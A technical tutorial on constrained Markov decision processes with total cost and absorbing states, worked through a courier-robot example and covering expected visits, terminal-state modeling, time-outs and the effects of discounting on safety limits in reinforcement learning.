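# Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost and absorbing states

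## Episodes that end: the model and a worked example

A Markov decision process models a task that unfolds in steps, where what happens next depends on both chance and a decision-maker's choices. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, list uses for one large family of these models, including steering a flexible needle through human tissue, inventory control and asset pricing. In a constrained Markov decision process, the decision-maker tries to minimize one kind of cost while keeping other kinds below fixed limits. For example, a delivery should be quick, but the vehicle must not break down too often.

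Many tasks of this sort end when, for example, the parcel arrives or the vehicle breaks down. After that, nothing happens and no further costs arise. In a model with total cost and absorbing states, costs are added without discounting until the episode ends, however many steps that takes, and the ceilings apply to the expected sums.

### States, actions and policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. In each state $x$ the decision-maker picks one of the available *actions* $a$, and the process moves to a state $y$ with *transition probability* $P(y \mid x,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. If a robot's battery runs down, for example, the state must include the battery level.

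A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. In general, it may depend on the entire history of the process and may choose actions at random. A *stationary policy* depends only on the current state, not on the time step. It may still randomise, for example by going left at a particular junction with probability 0.3. A deterministic stationary policy assigns a single action to each state, which makes it easy to write down and audit.

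An *absorbing state* is one that the process never leaves once it has entered, and in which no further cost arises. Three such states cover most practical cases: a goal, a failure, and a "quit" state for attempts that somebody calls off. The run from the start to the first absorbing state is an *episode*, and its length in steps, $T$, is random. If each action $a$ in state $x$ costs $c(x,a)$, the expected *total cost* of a policy $\pi$ is

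$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(X_t, A_t)\right],$$

where $X_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. A single episode can cost far more than this average.

For the constrained problem, let $d_1, \dots, d_L$ be further costs, with expected totals $D_1(\pi), \dots, D_L(\pi)$ that add up in the same way, and give each one an upper limit $b_i$, its *budget*. The task is then to

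$$\text{minimise } C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } D_i(\pi) \le b_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, L.$$

Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, state the problem in this form for finitely many states and actions and for costs that are never negative. They also point out that the best policy generally depends on where the process starts, whereas without budgets one policy can be best from every state. A budget applies to the cost of the whole episode, averaged over the possible starting points, so a policy that stays within it from one start may exceed it from another.

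All of this assumes that the sums are finite, which must be checked separately. In a *transient model*, every policy spends a finite expected time in each non-absorbing state. In an *absorbing model*, every policy reaches the set of absorbing states in finite expected time. Chow and colleagues note that the two definitions are equivalent when the state space is finite.

### Two other ways of adding up costs

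The discounted criterion multiplies a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1, so later costs count for less and the sum stays finite even if the process runs forever. Hordijk (1974), in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Potential Theory*, treats a discounted process as one that survives each step with the same probability, which makes discounting a special case of total cost.

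The long-run average criterion divides the accumulated cost by the number of steps and takes the limit as that number grows. It suits a process that never ends, such as a queue at a server. It is useless for episodes because every policy that finishes in finite expected time has a long-run average cost of zero.

Total cost suits tasks that are certain to end, but at a time not known in advance. Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016) make this case for robots in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, because a planner cannot fix a horizon beforehand and a mission's costs do not shrink over time. Current practice in safe reinforcement learning (training a policy by trial and error under safety limits) is mixed. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) formulates the constrained problem with discounting but notes that many safety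 tasks put the limit on an undiscounted sum over the episode.

### The courier robot

A courier robot at a depot has a parcel to deliver. At each step, it tries one of two routes to the customer. The fast route is short but risky, and the slow route is long and often blocked but safer. An attempt can deliver the parcel, wreck the robot, or leave the robot at the depot, free to choose again.

| Action at the depot | Reaches the goal | Fails | Stays at the depot |
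|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| slow | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The goal and the failure state are absorbing, so the robot makes decisions only at the depot. The first cost is 1 per step, so its expected total is the expected number of steps. The second cost is 1 when the robot enters the failure state and 0 otherwise. Since the robot can enter that state at most once in an episode, the expected total of the second cost is the *failure probability*, the chance that the episode ends in failure.

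Take the policy that always picks "fast". The first step certainly takes place. The second takes place only if the robot is still at the depot, which has probability 0.5, the third with probability $0.5^2$, and so on. The expected number of steps is the sum of these probabilities, a geometric series:

$$1 + 0.5 + 0.5^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.5} = 2.$$

Each step that takes place carries a 0.05 chance of failure. Failure at step $t$ (counting from zero) therefore has probability $0.5^t \times 0.05$, and adding over all steps gives

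$$0.05 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.5^2 + \cdots) = 0.05 \times 2 = 0.10.$$

Always-fast thus takes 2 steps on average and fails in 10% of episodes. The other 90% end at the goal ($0.45 \times 2 = 0.90$).

For the policy that always picks "slow", the chance of staying is 0.8, so the series sums to $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ steps. The robot fails with probability $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$ and delivers with probability $0.19 \times 5 = 0.95$.

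The slow route is five times safer per attempt but only twice as safe per delivery, because the robot needs two and a half times as many attempts on average. This is easy to overlook when risk is estimated per step but the person responsible cares about the whole job. Some episodes also run much longer than average. About 11% of always-slow episodes ($0.8^{10}$) take more than ten steps, and episode length has no upper bound.

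Suppose the operator tolerates failure in at most 7% of episodes. Always-fast fails in 10%, which exceeds this limit. Always-slow fails in 5%, two percentage points below the limit, but takes 5 steps instead of 2. The problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected number of steps among all policies whose failure probability is at most 0.07.

The robot has options besides the two deterministic stationary policies. It could toss a biased coin at every step. It could toss one coin at the start of the episode and keep to the resulting route, following what is called a *mixture policy*. It could also try the slow route a few times and switch to the fast one if that fails. Chow and colleagues report two standard results. First, some stationary policy is always at least as good as any policy that uses the history, so it is enough to search the stationary ones. Second, a constrained problem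 may require randomisation, whereas an unconstrained one never does, so the search must include randomised policies.

The courier example closely resembles the single-robot model of Chow and colleagues, in which a robot crosses a map from junction to junction and chooses both the next junction and the time to spend getting there. A "safety function" gives the probability that the robot survives each stretch, which never falls as the robot takes longer. A breakdown sends the robot to a failure state, where a cost of 1 makes the expected total equal the probability of failure, as with the courier. However, Chow and colleagues minimise the failure probability and put the budget on expected travel time. They mention the courier's version, which minimises time and caps the failure probability, as a possible alternative and leave it to future work.

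### Expected visits

Both calculations for the courier had the same shape. A geometric series counted how often the robot would use the route, and a multiplication turned that count into a cost. The count is worth a name. The *expected visits* to a state-action pair, which much of the literature calls the occupation measure, are the expected number of times the process uses that pair before absorption:

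$$\rho_\pi(x,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(X_t = x,\ A_t = a) \quad \text{for every non-absorbing state } x.$$

Each term is a probability, but the sum can exceed 1. Under always-fast, the courier's expected visits are 2 for (depot, fast) and 0 for (depot, slow). Under always-slow, they are 0 and 5.

From these numbers every expected total follows by multiplying and adding:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_{x,a} \rho_\pi(x,a)\, c(x,a),$$

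and likewise for each $D_i$. To put the failure cost into this form, charge each action its chance of causing a failure, 0.05 for "fast" and 0.01 for "slow". Two visits at 0.05 give 0.10, and five visits at 0.01 give 0.05, as before. Once the visits are known, a new cost (battery charge, say, or noise in a residential street) needs no new analysis of the process, only another set of prices.

Expected visits also provide two quick checks on a model or code. First, the visits summed over all state-action pairs must equal the expected time to absorption, as Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023) show in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*. The courier example passes this check, with sums of 2 for always-fast and 5 for always-slow. Second, the expected number of visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals, including those from the state itself.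 The courier always starts at the depot, and half of its fast attempts and 80% of its slow attempts leave it there, so the balance is $2 = 1 + 0.5 \times 2$ for always-fast and $5 = 1 + 0.8 \times 5$ for always-slow. If a simulator's visit counts fail to balance by more than sampling noise, there is a bug in its transitions or bookkeeping.

The balance equations, the objective and the budgets are all linear in the visits, so a linear program can solve the constrained problem. The original question was about policies, and the objective and the budgets are not linear in the policy, because changing the courier's chance of picking "fast" at each step also changes how many steps there will be.

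### Where the model came from

Total-cost problems that end were first studied as pursuit problems, in which the task ends when the target is caught. Guillot and Stauffer trace them to work by Eaton and Zadeh in 1962. Sladký (1968), in *O Eatonově-Zadehově metodě*, restates the task as steering a random process from a known state to a prescribed final state at the least expected cost. James and Collins (2006), in *An Analysis of Transient Markov Decision Processes*, say that Eaton and Zadeh assumed positive costs, and credit Arthur Veinott with defining a transient policy. In his 1969 paper, Veinott assumed that every deterministic stationary policy is transient. Others continued the work under names such as "first passage problems" and "stochastic shortest paths", so a literature search under any one name will miss a good deal.

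Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, attribute absorbing models to Hordijk. He called a policy absorbing if the probability that the process is still running tends to zero. The modern definition, used by Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, is stronger and requires a finite expected time to absorption under every policy. Hordijk and Kallenberg added further constraints to the linear program for transient policies in 1984, and Eitan Altman built a general constrained theory in the 1990s. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1996) studies which expected numbers of visits the different classes of policies can achieve when the state space is countably infinite and costs have no upper bound. In a sequel with the same main title, Altman (1998) studied the multipliers that convert a unit of a constrained cost into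 units of the objective.

Machine-learning researchers later adopted the model. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) minimise the expected cost up to the first arrival in a terminal state, under a limit on a second expected total. They assume a fixed upper bound on the length of every episode, which they justify by the time-outs common in training. The courier example has no such bound unless somebody adds one. In more recent theoretical work, *Extreme Occupation Measures in Markov Decision Processes with an Absorbing State*, Piunovskiy and Zhang allow some policies to have infinite expected visits. They prove that any finite set of expected visit counts that is not a blend of others comes from a deterministic stationary policy.

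## Choosing the terminal states and the costs

In a total-cost model, the modeler must decide which events end an episode and when each cost is incurred. A poor choice still gives a valid model, so the solver will report no error and will return the best policy for a slightly different problem from the one intended.

### When an expected total is a probability

The courier's failure cost totals either 0 or 1 in each episode, so its average is the failure probability. Geibel and Wysotzki proved this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005) for what they call error states, such as a chemical plant at a pressure that could make it explode. They add the cost of 1 a step late, when the process moves from the error state to an extra absorbing state. This gives an episode that starts in an error state a failure probability of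 1, whereas a cost added on entry to the error state would miss that failure.

The proof needs the process to pay the 1 at most once. Suppose instead that the unsafe state is a patch of ice, which a robot can leave and enter again, and that every step on the ice costs 1. The total $N$ now counts visits, and

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \Pr(N \ge 1) \times \mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The last factor is the average number of visits in episodes that touch the ice. It is at least 1, so the expected total is an upper bound on the probability of touching the ice. If 1% of episodes touch the ice and each of those makes five visits, the expected total is 0.05. An operator who sets a budget of 0.02, intending to let at most 2% of episodes touch the ice, would reject this policy even though its probability is half that limit. Expected totals can also rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that touches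 the ice in 4% of episodes, with one visit in each, has a total of 0.04, so it looks safer than the first policy even though it is four times as likely to touch the ice.

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Chow and colleagues describe limits on the expected number of visits to a hazardous region and limits on the probability of reaching it. Limits on visits suit problems such as maintenance, where a system can tolerate a hazardous condition a certain number of times, while limits on reaching the region suit harm that occurs at first contact. They prove that a policy which keeps its expected visits below some number also keeps its probability of reaching the region below that number. This guarantees nothing useful for budgets of 1 or more, since a probability is never greater than 1. In their experiments, a vehicle crosses a 25 by 25 grid and incurs a cost of 1 each time it is on an obstacle.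 The budgets are 1 and 5, so a policy could hit an obstacle in every episode and still meet either one.

To limit the probability of reaching a region that the process can leave, they add one bit of memory to the state. The bit is 1 until the process has visited the region and 0 afterwards, and the cost applies only while the bit is 1. This at most doubles the number of states. The bit must change after the charge for the first visit. In one appendix formula, it changes on arrival, which would make the first visit free, but the transition probabilities given shortly afterwards have the right order.

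Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, use the same cost of 1 for failure and state that the expected total "directly corresponds to the probability of failure". That holds only if the total is undiscounted and the failure state is absorbing, and their definitions require neither. Their expected total is discounted, which makes it lower than the probability (elsewhere they do call it "essentially" the discounted probability). Some of their examples have an absorbing failure state anyway, such as the death of a patient. Their legged robot example does not, and the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever the next state is a fallen one. If it falls in 1% of episodes and stays down for five steps each time, the expected undiscounted total is 0.05, although the probability of failure is 0.01.

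A failure probability is also uninformative if failure is the only way for an episode to end. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, point out that the probability of staying safe for ever is typically zero unless some policy can make the system almost surely safe. If the courier had no customer and drove for ever, it would eventually fail with probability 1 on either route. Jang and colleagues therefore compare policies by how fast the chance of survival shrinks. The courier's chance of survival would be multiplied by 0.95 at each step on the fast route and by 0.99 on the slow one. If the model has a goal or a "quit" action, the failure probability can differ between policies and so can be used to compare them.

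### When failure is the quickest way out

Costs stop at absorption, whichever absorbing state the process has entered. If the cost is elapsed time, it stops accumulating after a wreck just as it does after a delivery.

To see the effect, give the courier a third action, "crash", which takes one step and always wrecks the robot, and raise the failure budget to 15%. Always-fast now meets the budget with five percentage points to spare. Let $f$ and $k$ be the expected visits to (depot, fast) and (depot, crash). The slow route needs more steps per delivery, so the optimum leaves it out. The balance equation for the depot and the fully spent budget give

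$$f + k = 1 + 0.5f, \qquad 0.05f + k = 0.15.$$

The solution is $f = 17/9$ and $k = 1/18$. The optimal policy for the problem as stated therefore crashes on purpose in one episode out of 18, by choosing "crash" with probability 1/35 at each step. This reduces the expected time from 2 steps to $17/9 + 1/18 = 35/18$, or about 1.94, which isn't worth the drop in the share of parcels delivered from 90% to 85%.

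With the original 7% limit, the optimal policy includes no deliberate crashes. Switching from always-slow to always-fast saves three steps and adds five percentage points of failure, which is 0.6 steps saved per point. Crashing deliberately saves only about 0.011 steps per point, so going fast is a much better use of the allowed failure. Deliberate crashes appear only when the limit exceeds the 10% that always-fast needs.

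The remedy is to charge for failure in the objective as well. Add a terminal cost $M$ to the first cost when the robot enters the failure state. Always-fast then costs $2 + 0.10M$ and the crashing policy costs $35/18 + 0.15M$. Always-fast is cheaper when $0.05M > 1/18$, that is, when

$$M > \tfrac{10}{9}.$$

The same reasoning works in larger models. Take the policy that the designer wants, and let $V(x)$ be its expected remaining cost from state $x$ and $p(x)$ its failure probability from there, both without the terminal cost. Failing on purpose, at an immediate cost of $c$, does not pay if

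$$M > \frac{V(x) - c}{1 - p(x)}.$$

For the courier this is $(2-1)/(1-0.1) = 10/9$ again. The condition must hold in every state where failure is possible, and the states farthest from the goal usually require the largest $M$. A natural value is often the time it takes to collect the wreck and send another robot. For the courier, a value of two steps would be enough.

However, a terminal cost cannot replace the budget. For any $M$ between 10/9 and 60, the courier's best unconstrained policy is always-fast, with 10% failures. Above 60 it is always-slow, with 5%. No value of $M$ picks out a policy with 7%. Geibel and Wysotzki similarly objected that large negative rewards for errors discourage the errors but leave the remaining risk unknown. Robot designers still often set such rewards by hand. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated car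 receives 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. The designers chose these sizes to outweigh the small rewards for movement. These rewards imply some level of risk, but finding it would require testing the trained policy.

Ending a process early cancels the rewards or costs it would have collected afterwards. If rewards are positive, this acts as a penalty, even if the designer never specified one, whereas avoiding positive costs is an advantage. Geibel and Wysotzki observed the penalty on a small grid with a reward of 1 at the goals and nothing elsewhere. A policy chosen for reward alone kept the risk within a 13% limit from 23 of the 25 non-error squares, because an error forfeits the goal. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), by contrast, a "fear" signal meant to keep a game-playing agent away from danger produced a small negative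 reward at every step. Ending the game then became optimal, and episodes got shorter.

### Deadlines and time-outs

Suppose the customer refuses the parcel after ten steps. The robot's chance of moving to a "too late" state now depends on the time as well as its location, so the state must include a clock. The single depot state becomes ten, one for each step at which the robot may still try. On the last attempt, the slow route delivers with probability 0.19 and the fast one with 0.45, so it may make sense to start with the slow route and switch to the fast one later, which a rule based only on location cannot do.

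Some tasks constrain the final state. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) adds up undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps and requires that a quantity such as a battery's charge end close to a target with at least a given probability. In a total-cost model of this problem, the last step leads to one of two absorbing states, "on target" or "off target". Entering "off target" costs 1, and the budget is one minus the required probability.

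A state that contains only the step number may not be enough. Geibel and Wysotzki studied a tank that feeds a distillation column for a fixed number of steps, with a controller that sees only the step number. The step number is enough for the objective, which depends on the outflow that the controller chooses. But the risk of overflow depends on past outflows, so if the outflow has been zero from the start, the tank is probably filling up. They therefore added the list of past actions to the state. In any constrained model, a state that is adequate for the objective may be inadequate for one of the limits, so it should be checked against each of them.

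Training software usually also has a time limit, which is not part of the task. When the software stops an episode after ten steps, the courier is still at the depot with a parcel to deliver, and counting the stop as absorption would set all its remaining costs to zero. Under always-slow, a ten-step cap cuts off 11% of episodes and lowers the measured failure probability from 5% to 4.5%. A five-step cap lowers it to 3.4%, so the policy would appear to meet a 4% failure limit that it breaks.

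The usual remedy in learning is to add the current estimate of future value to the update after a time limit, but to add nothing after a true terminal state. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Chow and colleagues justify bounded episodes by time-outs. The bound keeps the sums finite, but if it is part of the task, the state should include the elapsed time.

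Many simulators mix the two kinds of ending. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists conditions that researchers have used to end episodes in the driving simulator CARLA, including being stuck in traffic, driving past the destination, collecting too much negative reward and showing no training progress over many episodes. Driving past the destination can be an absorbing event. The amount of reward collected so far can end an episode only if it is part of the state. Lack of training progress is a fact about the learner, so it does not belong in the model.

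### Ending the episode at the first violation

Robot-learning systems often end an episode as soon as the robot breaks a limit. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) argues that an ideal policy never breaks the limits, so the robot doesn't need to learn what to do after breaking one, and algorithms for unconstrained problems can then solve the task. *Recovery RL* (2020) also ends episodes this way and notes that, without discounting, the expected number of violations then equals the probability of a future violation.

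That settles how risk is counted, but it also changes the objective. In the tank problem, Geibel and Wysotzki end the episode at the first breach and set all later costs to zero. They reason that further breaches cannot increase the chance of at least one, so the controller could use the ideal outflow from then on. A breach therefore eliminates all later costs, as the crash does in the courier example, and only the limit on risk discourages it.

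With positive rewards, ending the episode can make a recoverable mishap seem much worse than it is. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) studied this in *ReBound* with one-tenth-scale cars that learn to drive fast. After most collisions, a fixed controller frees the car within a few seconds and driving resumes. Treating the collision as terminal omits all reward after the recovery, which they call a "hidden collision penalty". The error is larger when recovery is quicker, since more driving remains. Treating the collision as a time-out understates the harm, because it counts the recovery as instantaneous. Their method adds the value after recovery, discounted by the time the recovery took. They combine it with reward centring, which subtracts the average reward from every reward to steady the estimates.

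The table gives average returns in simulation, with the share of test episodes that ended in a collision in brackets.

| Treatment of a collision in training | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the episode | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
| Time-out | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
| Recovery time counted, with centring | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |
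| Recovery time counted, without centring | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |

The last row affects how much the results prove, because on all three tracks, correct accounting alone produced less reward than ending the episode. The large gains required both correct accounting and centring. On a real track, with one training run per method, the full method averaged 2.00 metres per second, compared with 1.36 when collisions ended the episode.

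*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates the effect of ending an episode early more cleanly. A robot starts from an existing policy and improves it using the moments when an expert presses the emergency stop. When the researchers marked these stops as terminal, the robot learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed. This happened even with the reward for interventions set to zero, so the early ending alone was responsible. The researchers now treat the stops as interruptions of data collection instead.

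If the courier robot breaks down and the repair takes three steps, the model should delay the robot by three steps and return it to the depot. If the operator also wants to limit breakdowns, a separate cost can count them. Only a breakdown that nobody can repair during the episode should lead to the absorbing failure state.

A compromise is to end the episode with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", introduced this for legged robots. Its designers argued that ending the episode at every violation hampers exploration and teaches the robot nothing about recovery. If $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, the termination probability is

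$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i^{\max} \min\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

Here $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i^{\max}$ is a ceiling that the designer sets for each limit. The simulation continues, and only the future reward changes: it is multiplied by $1-\delta$.

This replaces a budget with a penalty. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the reformulation holds only in special cases of constrained learning, but considers these sufficient for most robot control. The number $\delta$ is a tool for training and does not measure how often the robot fails. The method also relies on positive rewards. If it were applied to the courier's step count, a violation would cancel future costs, so the method would encourage violations.

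Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to train a simulated spacecraft that grips a tumbling piece of debris and stops its rotation. Only a collision between the debris and the spacecraft's body actually ends an episode. They prefer terminations to budgets because a policy can use up its budget at the worst moment, for instance by pressing too hard at first contact and gently afterwards. This objection is sound for a budget on accumulated excess force, but it does not apply to a budget on the probability of entering an absorbing "target broken" state, because pressing gently afterwards cannot undo a break.

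### One failure state or several

With a single failure state, every failure counts as equally bad. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank, a wrong fluid level and a wrong concentration of either substance lead to the same outcome, and one limit covers them all. Jang and colleagues also use one termination state. In their test with a robot arm that pours almonds into a pan, a spilled almond and a collision count as the same violation. They leave differences in severity to future work.

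Splitting the courier's failure state shows what a single limit can hide. Suppose that some failures only wreck the robot and others injure a passer-by. On the fast route, the 0.05 chance of failure consists of 0.04 for a wreck and 0.01 for an injury. On the slow route, which runs past a school, the 0.01 consists of 0.005 for each. Multiplying by the expected visits gives:

| Policy | Wreck only | Injury | Any failure |
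|---|---|---|---|
| always-fast | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| always-slow | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

Always-slow meets a joint limit of 7% and always-fast does not, but the reverse is true for a limit of 2.2% on injuries. This is because the robot passes the school more often on the slow route, even though each attempt is less likely to injure someone.

An episode can end in only one absorbing state, so the total probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of the separate failure states. Budgets of 5% for wrecks and 2% for injuries therefore limit failures to 7% overall, while a joint budget of 7% would allow all of them to be injuries. Ending in one failure state also rules out the others, so if the courier has the "crash" action and a budget for injuries alone, it can meet that budget by wrecking itself at once. Every failure state therefore needs its own budget, or a joint budget must cover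 them all.

The constraints-as-terminations method requires a related choice. Because it takes a maximum, only the limit with the largest term affects the reward at a given step. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that limits with equal ceilings may therefore have unequal influence. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found that even a single limit can become ineffective if it covers two phases of a task. Their spacecraft should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second while it grips the debris, but it approaches at about 0.1. The approach exceeds the limit by 0.09, which sets the scale $c_i^{\max}$. An excess of 0.01 during the grip then produces a termination probability of only about 0.03.

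They replaced the limit with a loose one that always applies and a strict one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The same excess now gives a probability of about 0.5. With the two limits, the spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials, whereas training with the single strict limit failed.

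## Why episodic safety limits are usually left undiscounted

A failure probability is an undiscounted total, because a wreck at step 300 counts as much as a wreck at the start. Reinforcement-learning software usually has a built-in discount factor $\gamma$, which is easy to leave on for the safety cost. The limit then applies to the discounted cost rather than the failure probability, and the difference between the two grows with the length of the episodes.

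### Discounting as an extra exit

Multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ has the same effect on an expected total as giving the episode one more way to end. Suppose that after each step, once the robot has incurred that step's cost, a lottery ends the episode with probability $1-\gamma$ and at no charge. Let $N$ be the last step that the lottery allows. Step $t$ can take place only if the episode has survived $t$ draws, so $\Pr(N \ge t) = \gamma^t$. The draws are independent of everything the robot does, and therefore

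$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\{t \le N\}\, d(X_t,A_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, d(X_t,A_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{t \le N\}$ is 1 if the lottery allows step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The left side is an undiscounted total in a model with one more absorbing state. The right side is the discounted total in the original model.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give this identity in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* and credit it to Martin Puterman's textbook. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) calls the extra state a cemetery and gives a cancelled contract as one possible reason for entering it. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) derive the same equivalence with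 an extra factor of $1-\gamma$, because they use $P(N = t)$ where they need $P(N \ge t)$. The factor would not change which policy has the lowest total, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ it would make a constrained total 100 times too small. Their safety theorems do not use it.

On the courier's slow route, an attempt leaves the robot at the depot with probability 0.80. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the lottery removes 1% of those robots, so the chance of staying falls to 0.792 and the other 0.008 goes to the exit. The expected number of steps falls from 5 to $1/0.208 \approx 4.81$, and the failure probability falls from 5% to $0.01/0.208 \approx 4.8\%$. Deliveries drop from 95% to 91.3%, and the remaining 3.8% of episodes end at the exit with neither a delivery nor a failure.

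Discounting barely changes the failure figure because the courier's episodes are short. They take two or five steps, whereas an episode that could end only by random stopping, with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, would last $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps on average.

### A long corridor and a late danger

Now let a robot drive down a corridor that takes 500 steps, with a 0.0002 chance of failure at each. It gets through with probability $0.9998^{500} \approx 0.905$, so it fails in 9.5% of episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted failure cost is

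$$\sum_{t=0}^{499} 0.99^t \times 0.9998^t \times 0.0002 \approx 0.0195.$$

An operator who compares this number with a 2% limit would approve the policy, although it fails almost five times as often as the limit allows. The figure of 1.95% is a correct failure probability in the model with the lottery, but robots in that model drive only about 97 of the 500 steps on average, and fewer than one in 150 reaches the far end.

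Discounting can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one policy fails with probability 3% at the first step, another fails with probability 20% at step 300, and neither can fail at any other step. With a discount factor of 0.99, their discounted failure costs are 0.03 and $0.2 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 0.0098$. The first policy's cost is about three times the second's, though it fails less than one-sixth as often. Changing the limit cannot correct this, because any limit on the discounted cost that admits the first policy also admits the second.

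A discount factor closer to 1 reduces both errors:

| $\gamma$ | Average steps the lottery allows | Corridor | 3% at the first step | 20% at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.95% | 3% | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 3% | 14.8% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9.3% | 3% | 19.4% |
| 1 | no lottery | 9.5% | 3% | 20% |

The error also depends on how often the controller makes a decision. If it decides twice as often, the same corridor takes 1,000 steps with half the risk at each. The robot still fails in 9.5% of episodes, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the discounted cost falls to about 1%. A limit on a discounted cost therefore has no definite meaning without the discount factor and the length of a step.

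### The case for discounting

Discounting still has advantages. If no step costs more than $d_{\max}$, the discounted total cannot exceed $d_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ under any policy, so there is no need to check that the policy ever finishes. This helps during learning, when an early policy may well drive in circles. Dewanto and Gallagher add that discounting reduces the variance of the gradient estimates that many learning methods use, though it introduces some bias. The variance falls because discounting gives little weight to costs far in the future, which are noisy.

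Discounting also stabilises the estimates of future value. Most methods start from a guess and repeatedly replace the value of each state with the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, this update is a *contraction*, meaning that each update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the same values from any starting guess.

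To see what can go wrong without it, give the courier a "wait" action that keeps it safely at the depot, and let the aim be to maximise the probability of delivery. The value $v$ of being at the depot must satisfy

$$v = \max\{\,0.45 + 0.5v,\;\; 0.19 + 0.8v,\;\; v\,\}$$

for the actions "fast", "slow" and "wait". The correct value is 0.95, but every larger number solves the equation too, because waiting reproduces whatever value the guess assigned. An initial estimate of 1 would never come down. Discounting at 0.99 multiplies each $v$ on the right by 0.99 and leaves one solution, about 0.913.

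This problem comes from the "wait" action. Without it, each attempt ends the episode with probability at least 0.2, so the undiscounted update already shrinks errors by a factor of 0.8, which is much faster than 0.99. In general, a transient model can be rewritten as a discounted one. Where some actions allow the process to continue forever, adding an artificial exit is a simple remedy. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces a discount factor because the undiscounted update for reaching a target safely may not contract, and interprets the factor as the probability that the episode continues.

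The same example shows a second weakness of an undiscounted reaching probability. Even with the correct value of 0.95, waiting has the same value as taking the slow route, because the robot can take the slow route later. A policy that picks any action with the highest value may therefore wait forever and deliver nothing. With the discount, waiting once lowers the value from 0.913 to 0.904, so the robot sets off.

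Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that must reach a known safe region before it fails. They show that the discounted value is the probability of arriving before both failure and an independent geometric deadline. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) had given the same interpretation for a similar problem. If the robot's motion is deterministic and $m(x)$ is the smallest number of steps in which it can arrive safely from $x$, the best discounted value is $\gamma^{m(x)}$, or zero if safe arrival is impossible. This value is positive exactly when the robot can succeed from $x$, and the quickest safe route attains it. The undiscounted value is 1 for every successful policy, however slow. Yun and colleagues therefore use the undiscounted value to define the task and the discounted value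 to train the policy.

The result about feasibility and speed relies on deterministic motion, where a policy either arrives or doesn't. When chance is involved, a discount can trade safety for speed. For the courier, the discounted probability of delivery is higher on the fast route whenever

$$\frac{0.45}{1-0.5\gamma} > \frac{0.19}{1-0.8\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, when } \gamma < \tfrac{52}{53} \approx 0.981.$$

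At $\gamma = 0.98$, the robot would take the fast route and fail in 10% of episodes instead of 5%, even though the task did not require speed.

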